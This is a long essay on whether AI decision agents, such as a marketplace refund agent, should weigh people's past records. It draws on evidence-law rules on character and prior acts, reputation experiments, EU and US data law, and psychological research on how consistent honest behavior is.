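Finally, looking must not change the facts that determine how the choice turns out. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A plot summary of the novel is free and relevant, but reading it spoils the novel. In a stranger example, a reliable predictor has put money in one of two boxes. She put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look out of the window before choosing, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. Looking is free, yet on a standard theory of rational choice you may do better not to look. Customers resemble this predictor when they behave differently because they expect the marketplace to read their records.

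Posner shows how such expectations could weaken the criminal law. A sentence deters crime only if committing the crime makes conviction more likely, so the deterrent is the sentence multiplied by the difference between the conviction rates of guilty and innocent defendants. Suppose the sentence is ten years, and juries convict 80% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones. Offending then adds seven years to a person's expected time in prison. If juries who heard about old crimes convicted 95% of guilty ex-offenders and 60% of innocent ones, offending would add only three and a half years. Posner notes that this loss would be partly offset because people would have more reason to avoid a first conviction. Whether this assumption holds is the subject of disputes about reform, deterrence and the chilling effect, in which people give up harmless conduct for fear of how it will look later.

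These gains may still be unfair. In the refund example, 475 honest customers have to send back a kettle because of their history, while other honest customers get their money at once. Schurz considers a similar problem in hiring. A woodworking factory needs someone strong, and men are stronger on average, so an applicant's sex is some evidence of strength. But if the factory tests each applicant's strength, knowing their sex no longer helps predict how well they will do the job. He concludes that the true remedy for unfair inferences is more direct evidence, not suppressing information. A video of the customer unpacking a cracked kettle would likewise make her flag almost irrelevant. In refund disputes, such direct evidence is often missing. Schurz concedes that in cases like this, relying on indirect evidence improves the average choice but causes some unfairness to individuals.

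### Does a trial rule apply outside court?

Supporters of using records point out that the American rule doesn't apply to bail, sentencing, hiring or lending. Goode quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who says it would be "pointless" to tell an insurance company that three earlier accidents shouldn't affect a driver's premium. Some defenders of the rule reply that an insurer is predicting accidents, not deciding who caused one, so the rule may still be a good model for deciding whether someone committed fraud.

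A more ambitious argument covers fraud findings too. Posner describes hiding evidence from jurors as an alternative to slow and possibly useless efforts to improve their reasoning. Jurors gain nothing by thinking harder, and they serve too briefly for anyone to retrain them. If tests show that an AI model gives flags too much weight, its developer can correct it, or calculate the probability separately and give the agent only the result. So if the ban exists because nobody can retrain jurors, it is a poor guide to what AI agents should see. Developers will still have to measure a model's performance to know how much correction it needs.

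The reply is that many of the decisions companies may hand to agents concern a past act, and that agents make them with fewer safeguards than a trial has. An agent may find that a customer committed fraud and then ban her from the site or report her to the police. She may get no hearing, lawyer or independent judge, and may never learn what evidence the agent used. Goode's case for abolishing the civil ban relies on such safeguards. He expects the parties to learn of the evidence in advance, a judge to exclude the worst of it, and the burden of proof to reflect what is at stake. His argument therefore gives little support to a marketplace that lacks these protections.

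Like the police, and unlike a civil court, the marketplace also chooses whom to investigate. Suppose it uses the flag to give the customer a fraud score of 24%, then passes both the score and the flag to the agent. If the agent doesn't account for the fact that the score already includes the flag, it will count the same old dispute twice, multiplying the odds by six again and arriving at 65%.

A supporter can answer that the agent should demand more certainty before it does more harm. If a false report to the police counts as very harmful, then by the same calculation that favored inspecting the kettle, the agent should never report anybody because of a flag. That is correct, but only if the calculation includes the customer's losses, and a marketplace has little reason to include them for someone it is about to ban. The argument from recalibration is a good reason not to copy the courtroom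 rule into software, but it justifies using a record in a fraud finding only if the developer has done the testing and the customer's losses count.

### Ratings that help strangers trade

Records are most obviously useful when strangers do business. A credit file lets a bank lend to someone it has never met, and seller ratings let people buy goods they can't inspect. The effect of the ratings themselves is hard to isolate, because experienced sellers also tend to write better listings and offer better goods.

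*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by having one person sell under several identities. John Swanson, a co-author, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and prepared matched pairs of postcard lots. The study randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his established identity and the other to a new one.

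Over 198 pairs, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from about 1% less to 19% more. Ratings may not explain all of the difference, because Swanson's known past customers made up a larger share of the bidders on his established account.

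All eight accounts belonged to the same reliable dealer, so the buyers who offered the new ones less did so because those accounts had no history. Their caution made sense, because a seller with bad ratings could easily open a new account. But it also hurts honest newcomers, as would an AI agent that trusted only people with long records.

In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each. Swanson then listed 35 more matched pairs. The accounts with negative ratings sold 14 lots and the clean ones sold 16, and the researchers found no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. Yet in older eBay data, early complaints predicted later ones. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 2.5% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller already had one, against 0.71% if the seller had none. Resnick and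 colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score on the listing and never opened the details.

Software has an advantage here because it can read every rating and might catch a warning that people miss. But an early blemish was only a modest warning, since 97.5% of the sales by sellers who had one brought no new complaint. Among sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, one earlier blemish made no detectable difference. A system that gave every bad rating the same weight would therefore misjudge long-established sellers.

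The postcard experiment measured what buyers would pay, not whether ratings keep sellers honest. Resnick and colleagues describe laboratory games that come closer to testing that. When players could see how strangers had behaved in earlier rounds, they trusted one another more and behaved more honestly. The record was useful partly because it changed people's behavior, so when Good's assumption that looking changes nothing fails, a record can become more valuable as well as less. But eBay's sellers could see their ratings and reply publicly to any they thought unfair, which a hidden flag doesn't allow.

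## The case for using a record only under set conditions

Evidence law doesn't treat the choice as all or nothing. Common-law courts hear about old conduct under certain conditions, and lawyers have argued over some of them for more than a century. Supporters of setting requirements in advance want AI systems to work in a similar way. For the refund agent, the courtroom conditions translate roughly as follows:

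| Condition | Legal source | Counterpart for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A purpose other than character | Rule 404(b)(2) | Use an old photograph to look for a copy, without judging her honesty |
| Similar, repeated and recent acts | *R. v. Handy* (Canada) | Count only recent claims of the same kind |
| Habit | Rule 406 | Count what she does nearly every time |
| Same kind of grave offense | Rules 413 to 415 | Allow the propensity inference openly for a few serious kinds of misconduct |
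| Age limit | Rule 609; the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law on credit and background files | Delete flags after a fixed period |
| Proof that the earlier act happened | Rule 104(b) | Ignore flags that nobody has confirmed |
| Notice and a chance to answer | Rule 404(b)(3); the Fair Credit Reporting Act | Show her the flag before ruling |

Courts apply several of these less strictly than the wording suggests, which matters to anyone who wants to copy them.

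### Purpose, similarity and habit

The purpose test in Rule 404(b)(2) would let the refund agent check whether an old photograph had been copied. An example in *Character Assassination* also passes this test. A man on trial for robbing a business had earlier stolen its key, which shows how he got in.

Canadian judges pay more attention to how closely the old conduct resembles the new. In *R. v. Handy*, a man accused of sexual assault said the complainant had consented, and the prosecution wanted his former wife to testify that he had been violent toward her. Yukon Courts' *R. v. J.B* (2011) restates the factors that the Supreme Court of Canada set for such evidence. They include how close in time the acts were, how similar they were in detail, how many there were, whether they shared a distinctive feature and whether anything important happened in between. The degree of similarity required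 depends on what the evidence is supposed to prove. The Supreme Court told judges to weigh these factors against how inflammatory the old acts are, whether they might distract the trial court, and whether the prosecution could make its point with less prejudicial evidence.

A marketplace could turn much of this into code. Two claims of cracked kitchenware within three months would count in judging a third, while a dispute over a late dress four years ago would not. The question about less prejudicial evidence is especially useful because it would lead the agent to ask for a video of the kettle, or the kettle itself, before opening her file. But somebody has to decide how similar the past claims must be, since "disputed a refund" covers almost everyone with a record and "disputed a refund for a cracked blue kettle" covers almost nobody.

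Rule 406, as published by U.S. Courts, is less strict about habits. It lets a court admit evidence of a person's habit to show that the person followed it on a particular occasion, even if there was no eyewitness. A habit is a regular response to a specific situation, and the usual example is always taking a certain staircase two steps at a time. Never checking the mirror before pulling out of a particular driveway is also a habit, whereas carelessness is a character trait.

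The habit rule allows an inference from past acts to present conduct, which Rule 404 otherwise forbids, because a habit is narrow and frequent enough to be informative. A few bad incidents are not enough. Bavli describes *Goldsmith v. Bagby Elevator Co.*, in which a Black employee sued for discrimination and offered evidence that supervisors had treated his coworkers the same way. The appeals court held that these incidents were not numerous and routine enough to be a habit. But it allowed the same evidence as proof of the company's intent to discriminate, so the ruling on habit did not change what the jury heard.

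An AI agent could apply the habit test more consistently than a court by counting occasions. A marketplace might require that a customer behaved the same way on at least nine of ten comparable occasions. Very few customers have a record like that for fraud, because a marketplace usually bans fraudsters before they build one. The condition would more often help people with good records, such as a buyer who has reported every duplicate refund she received.

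### An open exception for sexual offenses

Rules 413 to 415 drop the ban on propensity inferences for sexual assault and child molestation. If a defendant is on trial for sexual assault, the court may admit evidence that he committed any other sexual assault, and the jury may consider it "on any matter to which it is relevant". Rule 414 does the same for child molestation, and Rule 415 extends both to civil suits. The prosecutor must disclose the evidence at least 15 days before trial. The rules don't require a conviction for the other offense, limit how long ago it happened, or require the two offenses to resemble each other in detail.

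Congress created these rules in 1994 over the objections of the federal judiciary. Capra and Richter note that the Judicial Conference urged Congress to reconsider. *Empirical Fallacies of Evidence Law* (2013) criticizes Rules 413 and 414 on many grounds but accepts that they will remain. It therefore advises judges to use their discretion carefully, particularly when the case is close and the earlier acts are old.

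Under the exception, nobody has to pretend that the evidence serves some other purpose, as they do under a loose reading of Rule 404(b)(2). A jury may use the old assault to infer that the defendant is the sort of man who commits assaults, and his lawyer can attack that inference directly. A website that matches parents with babysitters might likewise announce that any confirmed report of harm to a child counts against a sitter permanently. It would choose this category because the harm is so serious, but it would still need to find out how well such reports predict later behavior. A marketplace would find it hard to justify a similar rule for reports of cracked kettles, because the harm is so much smaller.

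### Old entries and unproven ones

Rule 609, which covers the use of convictions to attack a witness's truthfulness, becomes much stricter after ten years. The period starts at conviction or release from confinement, whichever is later. After that, the conviction is admissible only if specific facts show that its probative value substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect, and the other side must get written notice. A pardon or certificate of rehabilitation can also make a conviction inadmissible. Courts have disagreed about when the ten-year period ends, and the amendment that the Judicial Conference's rules committee recommended in September 2026 would end it on the date of trial.

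The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act generally bars US credit bureaus and background-check firms from reporting debts in collection, arrests and most other bad news after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. It sets no limit for convictions, and its other limits don't apply to reports for jobs that pay $75,000 or more. European limits can be stricter. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that private credit agencies may not keep records of a person's release from debt after bankruptcy for longer than the public insolvency register does. Germany's register keeps them for six months.

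A fixed cutoff is crude, because a flag that is six years and eleven months old is hardly more informative than one a month older. The value of a record fades gradually, at a rate researchers can measure, and a statistical model could give each flag less weight as it ages. Deletion still has a practical advantage when a language model makes the decision, because the model may not discount "suspected fraud, 2017" in a customer's file by the right amount, or at all. The forty uneventful purchases from the same years should stay, since deleting them would hurt the people the limit is supposed to protect.

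Age limits don't address entries that were false from the start, and American courts are surprisingly lax about checking for these. In the leading case, *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), Guy Huddleston was on trial for selling stolen blank videotapes and said he hadn't known they were stolen. The prosecution wanted to show that he had earlier sold suspiciously cheap televisions from the same supplier. The Supreme Court held that the judge did not have to decide whether the televisions were stolen, only whether a jury could reasonably find that they were. Two years later, in *Dowling v. United States*, the Court allowed testimony about a break-in even though another jury had acquitted the defendant of it. In 2026, the Judicial Conference's rules committee approved for public comment a revision of Rule 104 that would keep the *Huddleston* standard.

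A jury hears testimony about the televisions and can reject it, but a refund agent usually sees only the word "suspicious" in a database. It can't tell whether an investigator confirmed the fraud, a seller complained, or another program flagged a new delivery address. A marketplace could improve on *Huddleston* by storing those as three different kinds of entry and letting the agent use only confirmed findings.

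In the kettle example, the flag's likelihood ratio of six already allows for mistaken flags, because it compares how often honest and dishonest claimants have one. But the agent might treat the claimant's flag as a proven fraud and then reason from what proven cheats usually do. It would then be giving full weight to an act she may never have committed.

### Notice and a chance to answer

Prosecutors must give notice under Rule 404(b)(3) so that the defendant has a fair opportunity to meet the evidence. Similarly, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that intends to reject an applicant because of a background report must first give her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. If she disputes an entry, the company that supplied the report normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete whatever it can't verify.

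For the refund agent, notice could be a single message: "We are taking into account a dispute from last March. Is there anything we should know about it?" The customer might reply that the courier later found that parcel in a neighbour's shed. Her answer is easy to collect, and it gives the agent evidence it could not have got from any amount of calibration. Giving notice is also much easier for software than for a court, since an agent can send ten thousand of these messages in a minute.

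The marketplace will worry that telling people about findings against them also teaches cheats how it detects them. That is a reason to keep some detection methods secret, such as how the software compares photographs, but a much weaker reason to hide a past finding from the person it concerns, because someone who cheated already knows what she did.

### Brides in the bath and lost parcels

Lawyers find the condition concerning repeated bad luck hardest to classify. In *Rex v. Smith*, George Joseph Smith stood trial only for murdering Bessie Mundy, the first of three of his wives to drown in the bath. One such drowning might be an accident, but three are very hard to explain that way. Lawyers call this reasoning the doctrine of chances.

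Canadian courts use a similar idea. The Yukon decision *R. v. Atlin* (2002) quotes a Supreme Court ruling that trial judges should ask whether the similarities establish the "objective improbability of coincidence".

Now suppose that a marketplace has a million customers who each placed 20 orders last year. One of them reported four parcels lost, and she has asked for a refund on the fourth. If 1% of parcels really do go missing, the chance that an honest customer loses exactly four of 20 is:

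4,845 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.00004, or about one in 24,000.

(The 4,845 is the number of ways to choose which four orders go missing.) One in 24,000 is the chance that an honest customer would have this record, not the chance that she is honest. To estimate the second, the agent has to compare honest customers with cheats. Suppose that one customer in a thousand is a cheat who reports a fifth of her orders lost. Among a million customers, about 41 honest ones and 218 of the 1,000 cheats would report exactly four lost orders. So about 84% of the 259 customers with this record would be cheats.

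Imwinkelried would call this reasoning about coincidence, not character. Bavli uses Bayesian inference, the method of updating from the kettle example, to argue that it does rely on propensity, and the parcel example supports his argument. If every customer were equally likely to lie about any given order, whatever she had done before, her other three claims would be no evidence about the fourth. They matter only because customers differ, and because someone who lied about three parcels is probably the sort of person who lies about parcels. In Smith's case, the improbability of three accidents suggests that at least one of the deaths was murder. To conclude that Bessie Mundy was murdered, jurors still need to assume that a man who drowned his other wives probably drowned her too.

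Bavli proposes an exception anyway because such evidence improves accuracy so much. Each event is ambiguous on its own, but several events of the same kind carry far more information, much as several measurements are better than one. He also expects an explicit exception to strengthen the ban elsewhere. Judges see that hiding the other two baths would be absurd, so they find a way around the rule, and later judges cite their reasoning to admit ordinary character evidence. In a later article, Bavli proposes rewording Rule 404(b)(2) so that it plainly excludes evidence that relies on character, and offers the exception for chance evidence as an optional addition.

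The parcel calculation is much less reliable than it looks, though, because it assumes that each honest loss is independent of the others. Suppose that 1% of the million customers live in buildings where thieves take one parcel in ten. About 898 of those 10,000 honest people will lose exactly four parcels in a year. That brings the number of customers with this record to about 1,157, of whom only 19% are cheats.

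Canadian courts face the same kind of problem when several witnesses describe similar assaults, because coincidence is improbable only if the witnesses didn't agree on a story. *Similar fact evidence and collusion* (2012) reports an Ontario appeal in which the court quoted *Handy*'s statement that collusion "rebuts the premise" on which such evidence is admissible. In *Handy*, the accused's former wife had met the complainant before the alleged assault and told her that she had received compensation as a victim. The Supreme Court held that when there is a realistic possibility of collusion, the prosecution must show that the evidence is probably free of it. By the same logic, a marketplace should have to use its delivery data, which the customer doesn't have, to check for a thieving courier or an unlocked lobby before it counts lost parcels against anyone.

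### How conditions erode

Conditions protect people only if decision-makers apply them, and Rule 404(b) is a discouraging precedent. Capra and Richter describe a scenario that they say recurs constantly in federal drug cases. Police chase a car, the driver escapes on foot, and officers find cocaine inside. Almost two years later, prosecutors charge a man who says he wasn't the driver. The judge lets the jury hear about his ten-year-old cocaine conviction to show "knowledge" and "intent", although the only dispute is who was driving. An appeals court then affirms the new conviction in a few lines.

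They trace this to the way many appeals courts read the rule. Those courts call it a rule of "inclusion" and admit other acts for any purpose on the list, even if the defendant doesn't dispute that point. Some also admit old misconduct without applying the rule at all if it is "inextricably intertwined" with the charged crime, a phrase nobody has clearly defined. Three federal appeals courts had begun to resist by requiring the propensity-free reasoning that the court demanded in *Gomez* and telling trial judges to ask whether the defendant contested the point.

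Capra and Richter considered writing those requirements into the rule but worried that new terms would produce years of litigation. They preferred to change the balancing test so that courts would admit other acts against a criminal defendant only if their probative value outweighed the unfair prejudice. The rulemakers chose a milder amendment in 2020, which according to U.S. Courts focused mainly on notice. An early draft would have made prosecutors identify a "non-propensity purpose", but the committee changed the phrase to "permitted purpose" before approving the amendment.

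The amendment doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In *Trial by Character*, Bavli (2026) reviewed cases to see how often judges still commit what he calls the permitted-purpose fallacy, admitting character evidence because it bears on a purpose the rule lists. He found that as many as 40% to 48% of admissions under Rule 404(b) were erroneous for this reason. The figure depends on his reading of the rule, which is stricter than that of many of the courts he reviewed. But his reading is close to the rule's text, and even half that error rate would be a poor result for a condition that trained judges apply in open court, with a lawyer there to object.

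An AI agent would probably stretch a condition like this more readily, since nobody objects while it is reasoning. In a jury trial, the judge decides what evidence the jury may hear, so jurors never see what the judge excludes. A refund agent that reads the whole file and then decides which parts to disregard lacks this protection, because it has already seen the parts it excludes.

A marketplace can have a simple program check each entry's age, type and confirmation status before the agent sees the file, and block any entry that the customer hasn't had a chance to answer. This works for nearly all the conditions in the table, but not for the condition that limits purpose. The agent needs to see the March photograph to compare it, and nothing then stops it from concluding that the customer is a cheat. Rule 105 deals with the same problem by having the judge instruct jurors to use the evidence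 only for its proper purpose. A developer could give the agent a similar instruction, but would have to test whether it has any effect. A better design might give the photographs to a separate program that reports only whether they match.

### European limits on scoring people

The European Union has written some of these conditions into law. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned some systems that score people over time by their social behavior or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior.

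This is close to the relevance requirement in *Handy*, with a proportionality test added. A landlord's AI system that turned tenants away because of their refund disputes would probably fail the relevance test. A marketplace that used those disputes to decide about refunds would pass it, but a lifetime ban over one cracked kettle might be disproportionate. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans treat it as legitimate for an online shop to offer faster refunds to customers with a good purchase history and few returns.

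Article 5 also bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The exemption resembles the preference for evidence that the act left behind, but the word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a police force could combine a profile with one other piece of information and argue that the ban no longer applies.

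Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, regulates how a decision is made more than what information it uses. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

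A refused $30 refund is probably too minor for the rule to apply, but losing an account can be serious enough. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had made automated decisions covered by the rule when it cut off several drivers for alleged fraud, because human involvement was little more than symbolic. A marketplace therefore can't avoid the rule by having someone approve automated decisions without really reviewing them.

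In December 2023, the Court of Justice also ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender that then refused someone a loan. The agency argued that it only calculated probabilities and that the lender made the decision. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data to reach its result, and that a formula alone is not enough. Together, the two rulings give European customers some protection against hidden risk scores that a marketplace passes from one program to another, if the consequences are significant.

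The protection may weaken, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could more easily rely on the contract exception, even where a human could have made the same decision.

### Are applicant scores consumer reports?

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so American job applicants are trying to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The Act's definition of a consumer report includes information bearing on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" when a reporting agency supplies it for decisions about credit, insurance or employment. Congress thus regulated character evidence outside court, mainly through rules on accuracy and notice and a right to dispute entries.

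In January 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in California over the software it sells to help large employers sort applicants. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, they allege that the company gathers information about applicants and scores their likelihood of success from zero to five, and that employers may discard people with low scores before a human looks at them. They argue that these scores are consumer reports, so applicants should have received disclosures, copies and a chance to correct mistakes. Unlike the applicant in the better-known *Mobley v. Workday*, they don't need to prove that the scores are biased. Eightfold has said that it relies on data provided by applicants or its customers and does not scrape social media.

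Much depends on whether Eightfold counts as a consumer reporting agency, a business that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. It looks more like a credit bureau if it adds information from elsewhere and sends back a judgment about the person, and more like a maker of spreadsheet software if it merely runs software on an employer's own files. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that interpreted the Act broadly in its application to algorithmic scores for workers, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025.

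A win for the plaintiffs would not help the refund customer. The Act excludes reports that contain only a company's own dealings with a person, so a marketplace that keeps its own flags for internal use doesn't have to give her any of these rights. Its position would be different if it sold the flags to other shops.

### What AI developers tell their models about users

General-purpose assistants have a different kind of rule, written by their developers. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave and mostly directs their attention away from the individual sender. Because Claude usually can't verify who is asking, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that works best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one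 sender in a million would misuse the answer. Other requests are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage.

That decision relies on a base rate, without a record. But the constitution also lets Claude change its answer when a conversation shows signs of harmful intent. Claude should help someone who asks how to reset the password to a bank account, but refuse someone who wants to reset a grandmother's password to steal her money. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, a model should likewise withhold help that it would give in another context if the conversation makes it clear that the user wants help with something illicit.

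Neither example requires a propensity inference. A user who announces a plan to rob her grandmother has said what her request is for, and a court would admit the statement as evidence of intent. The case is harder if she says it on Monday and asks an innocent question about bank passwords on Thursday. An assistant with persistent memory then has to decide whether Monday's remark still explains the request. Under the conditions from evidence law, it sensibly does, because the remark and the question are close in time and concern the same matter. It would not if she asked about bread on Thursday, or about passwords two years later.

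Set conditions also help with a user who claimed to be a nurse in March, a locksmith in May and a pharmacist in June. The assistant can notice that few people hold all three jobs without judging her character. It could tell her that the claims don't seem to fit together and ask about them. She may share the account with her family, which could explain the different jobs.

Verified access can replace some guesses from a person's chat history with more direct evidence. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, which began in February 2026, people who do defensive security work can verify their identity to use capable models with fewer refusals. Verification only shows who someone is, and a verified professional can still misuse a model, so such programs tend to keep monitoring how people use it. They also leave out people who have good reasons but no credentials, such as some students.

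One proposal from an online forum would go much further and have chatbots keep a hidden trust score for every user. The score would start at zero and vary by topic, so that someone with a history of self-harm could lose access to certain medical details but still get help with an unrelated job. The score would fall if the user admitted lying about why she wanted something, and recover over time with good behavior. Older incidents would count for less. A user who thought the model had wrongly refused her could appeal to a human, and staff would review urgent cases live.

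Several of these features match conditions that courts use, including closeness in subject and time and a chance to answer. But users can't effectively contest a score they don't know exists. The proposal also averages the topic scores into an overall score and lowers that score for anyone who mentions deceiving other people. A woman who tells the chatbot that she lied to her sister about a birthday party would look slightly less trustworthy when she asks about chemistry. The proposal includes no way for the model to establish that any of the recorded incidents happened. The model would rely on what people type into a chatbot, which includes jokes, fiction and questions asked for a friend.

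## How well past behavior predicts a person's next act

A chatbot that trusted a woman less about chemistry because she once lied to her sister about a party would be assuming that dishonesty carries over from one part of life to another. Psychologists have been testing that assumption for about a century, and each position on whether AI systems should use people's records depends on the answer. AI systems would lose nothing by ignoring records if past acts were almost no guide to the next one, but they would lose a lot if past acts were an excellent guide. The case for using records only under set conditions depends on some kinds of entry predicting behavior much better than others.

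### Children with a chance to cheat

In the 1920s the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody could find out. In one test, the researchers secretly copied the children's exam answers, then handed the papers back with a key so the children could mark their own work. Anyone whose answers had changed had cheated. Other tests let children pocket coins or exaggerate their results in an athletic contest.

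Hartshorne and May then calculated the correlation between a child's honesty in one test and the same child's honesty in another. A correlation of 0 means one result doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means it predicts the other perfectly. The correlation averaged about 0.23 between different kinds of test, but rose to about 0.7 when the children had two chances to copy from an answer key. Anderson (2012), in *Recognizing Character*, quotes their conclusion that honesty appears to be "a congeries of specialized acts" and doesn't depend much on a general trait.

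The setting also affected how many children cheated. Time magazine reported that when May tested 245 children at a Manhattan public school, 3% cheated under close watch, and more cheated once the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research and found that the correlation between people's behavior in one situation and their behavior in another rarely exceeded about 0.3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that one measure accounts for, so even 0.3 leaves 91% unexplained. Many psychologists concluded that behavior depends mostly on the situation. This was awkward for evidence law because, as Anderson notes, most people believe character predicts conduct well.

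### Twenty-five acts and the next one

Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that Mischel's critics and supporters were both looking at single acts. A single act is a poor measure of a person, just as one exam question is a poor measure of a student's knowledge of history. Epstein had students record their experiences every day for about a month, then compared odd days with even ones. The correlations between single days were mostly low, but many rose above 0.8 when he averaged about two weeks of days on each side.

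A little algebra explains how this can happen. Each act reflects partly the person and partly luck, mood and circumstances. Averaging many acts cancels most of the luck and leaves the person. If any two single acts correlate at *r*, then two separate averages of *n* acts each correlate at:

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2 and *n* = 25, that is 5/5.8, or about 0.86. But averaging the past does nothing to remove the luck from the next act. The correlation between an average of *n* past acts and one new act is:

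*r*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With the same numbers, that is 1/√5.8, or only about 0.42.

| Past acts in the average | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The question about the kettle depends on how well a person's whole record predicts what she did on one occasion. That correlation is 0.42, and more history of the same kind could not raise it above √0.2, or about 0.45. People who want the refund agent to ignore the record can accurately cite the correlation of 0.2 between one act and another, and people who want it to use everything can accurately cite the correlation of 0.86 between a long record and a person's general conduct, but neither figure measures how well a record predicts a single act.

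The 0.86 correlation is more relevant to instant refunds, because the marketplace wants to know how the customer will behave over the next twenty-five purchases, and one unlucky or out-of-character episode matters less. But that correlation requires twenty-five comparable acts from her past. With only one old dispute, the correlation with her average over the next twenty-five purchases falls back to 0.42, since the formula works the same way in both directions. The table also suggests that a system would gain little from reading ten years of chat logs to settle one dispute, because most of the possible improvement comes from the first few comparable acts.

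A correlation of 0.2 is still informative. In the kettle example, the flag's correlation with fraud is about 0.23, almost exactly what Hartshorne and May found between different tests, yet a flag raises the probability of fraud from 5% to 24%. When an act is rare, a weak correlation can change the odds a lot even though most of the people flagged are innocent.

In 1982 Mischel and Philip Peake objected that Epstein's averaging had mostly shown that people are stable over time in similar settings, which nobody had denied. They followed college students and found that a student who was conscientious in one way was only slightly more likely to be conscientious in another, even after averaging repeated observations. This affects the predictions in the table, which all depend on *r*. If acts in two parts of life correlate at only 0.05, even an endless record of acts in one would correlate with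 a single act in the other at no more than √0.05, or about 0.22.

William Fleeson reconciled much of this in 2001. He had students report several times a day, for about two weeks, how they had just been behaving. The typical student's behavior varied widely, from outgoing to withdrawn, but each student's average stayed much the same from one week to the next. Fleeson concluded that a trait describes how often a person acts in a certain way. He put the correlation between a person's behavior on one occasion and on another at about 0.30 at best. Anderson cites this figure to warn against relying on a single earlier act. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi et al., 2025) applies the later version of this theory to lying. A generally honest person may still lie when the truth threatens her self-image or a relationship.

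### New tests of whether liars keep lying

The best recent evidence suggests that dishonesty is more consistent than Hartshorne and May found. The University of Marburg's *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations* (2024) summarizes a study in which Isabel Thielmann and three colleagues gave 1,916 people up to three chances, as much as three years apart, to lie for money or to escape tedious work. The tasks included a mind game, a coin toss and a lottery.

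People were willing to lie in these tasks because nobody could catch an individual liar, but researchers can still estimate how many lied. If 100 people each toss a fair coin in private, about 50 should win, so if 75 claim a win, about 25 of the 50 losers lied. By repeating the task, researchers can also estimate whether the same people keep lying, because an honest person has only a one-in-eight chance of winning three tosses in a row. Thielmann and her colleagues developed a statistical model based on this idea and found strong consistency in most comparisons. Scores on personality questionnaires, especially for a trait called honesty-humility, also helped predict who lied and how consistently.

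In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), Thielmann attributes the disagreement with older work to how similar the situations were. Earlier researchers had compared very different temptations, while her team deliberately used situations with the same structure. This fits Hartshorne and May's figures, which were three times as high when children got the same chance to copy twice. Thielmann also warns against generalizing too freely from one situation to another. Her participants risked nothing by lying, unlike a customer who could lose her account.

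Studies that compare behavior across settings give weaker evidence that past behavior predicts a person's next act. A study by Tamás Keller and Hubert János Kiss, reported by the Hungarian research center HUN-REN KRTK (2024), found no consistent pattern between adolescents' dishonesty and eight background characteristics, including school grades and disruptive behavior at school. This gives little support for treating a disruptive pupil as a likely cheat. Some studies find no significant link between cheating in the laboratory and cheating outside it, but *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, an experiment with public transport passengers, reports one.

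The research therefore supports using records of closely similar conduct much more than it supports a general trust score. The legal scholar Susan Davies drew the same lesson for courts. According to Anderson's summary, she held that past acts predict better when they closely resemble the act in question, are numerous and are recent, and that some propensities may be stronger than others. The first three factors are close to those Canadian judges weigh under *Handy*. By these criteria, an earlier false claim about a cracked kettle is a much better predictor of another such claim than a lie to a sister is.

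### Predicting who will be arrested again

Lies in laboratory studies have low stakes, unlike the decisions that worry people most, which concern arrests, jobs and children. Of the tools that predict behavior for such decisions, the risk tools used by courts have been tested the most. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared one of them, COMPAS, with people they recruited online. The recruits read short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and the majority vote of a small group of recruits was right about 67% of the time. A simple formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions was also right about 67% of the time. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time, because a little under half of the defendants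 did.

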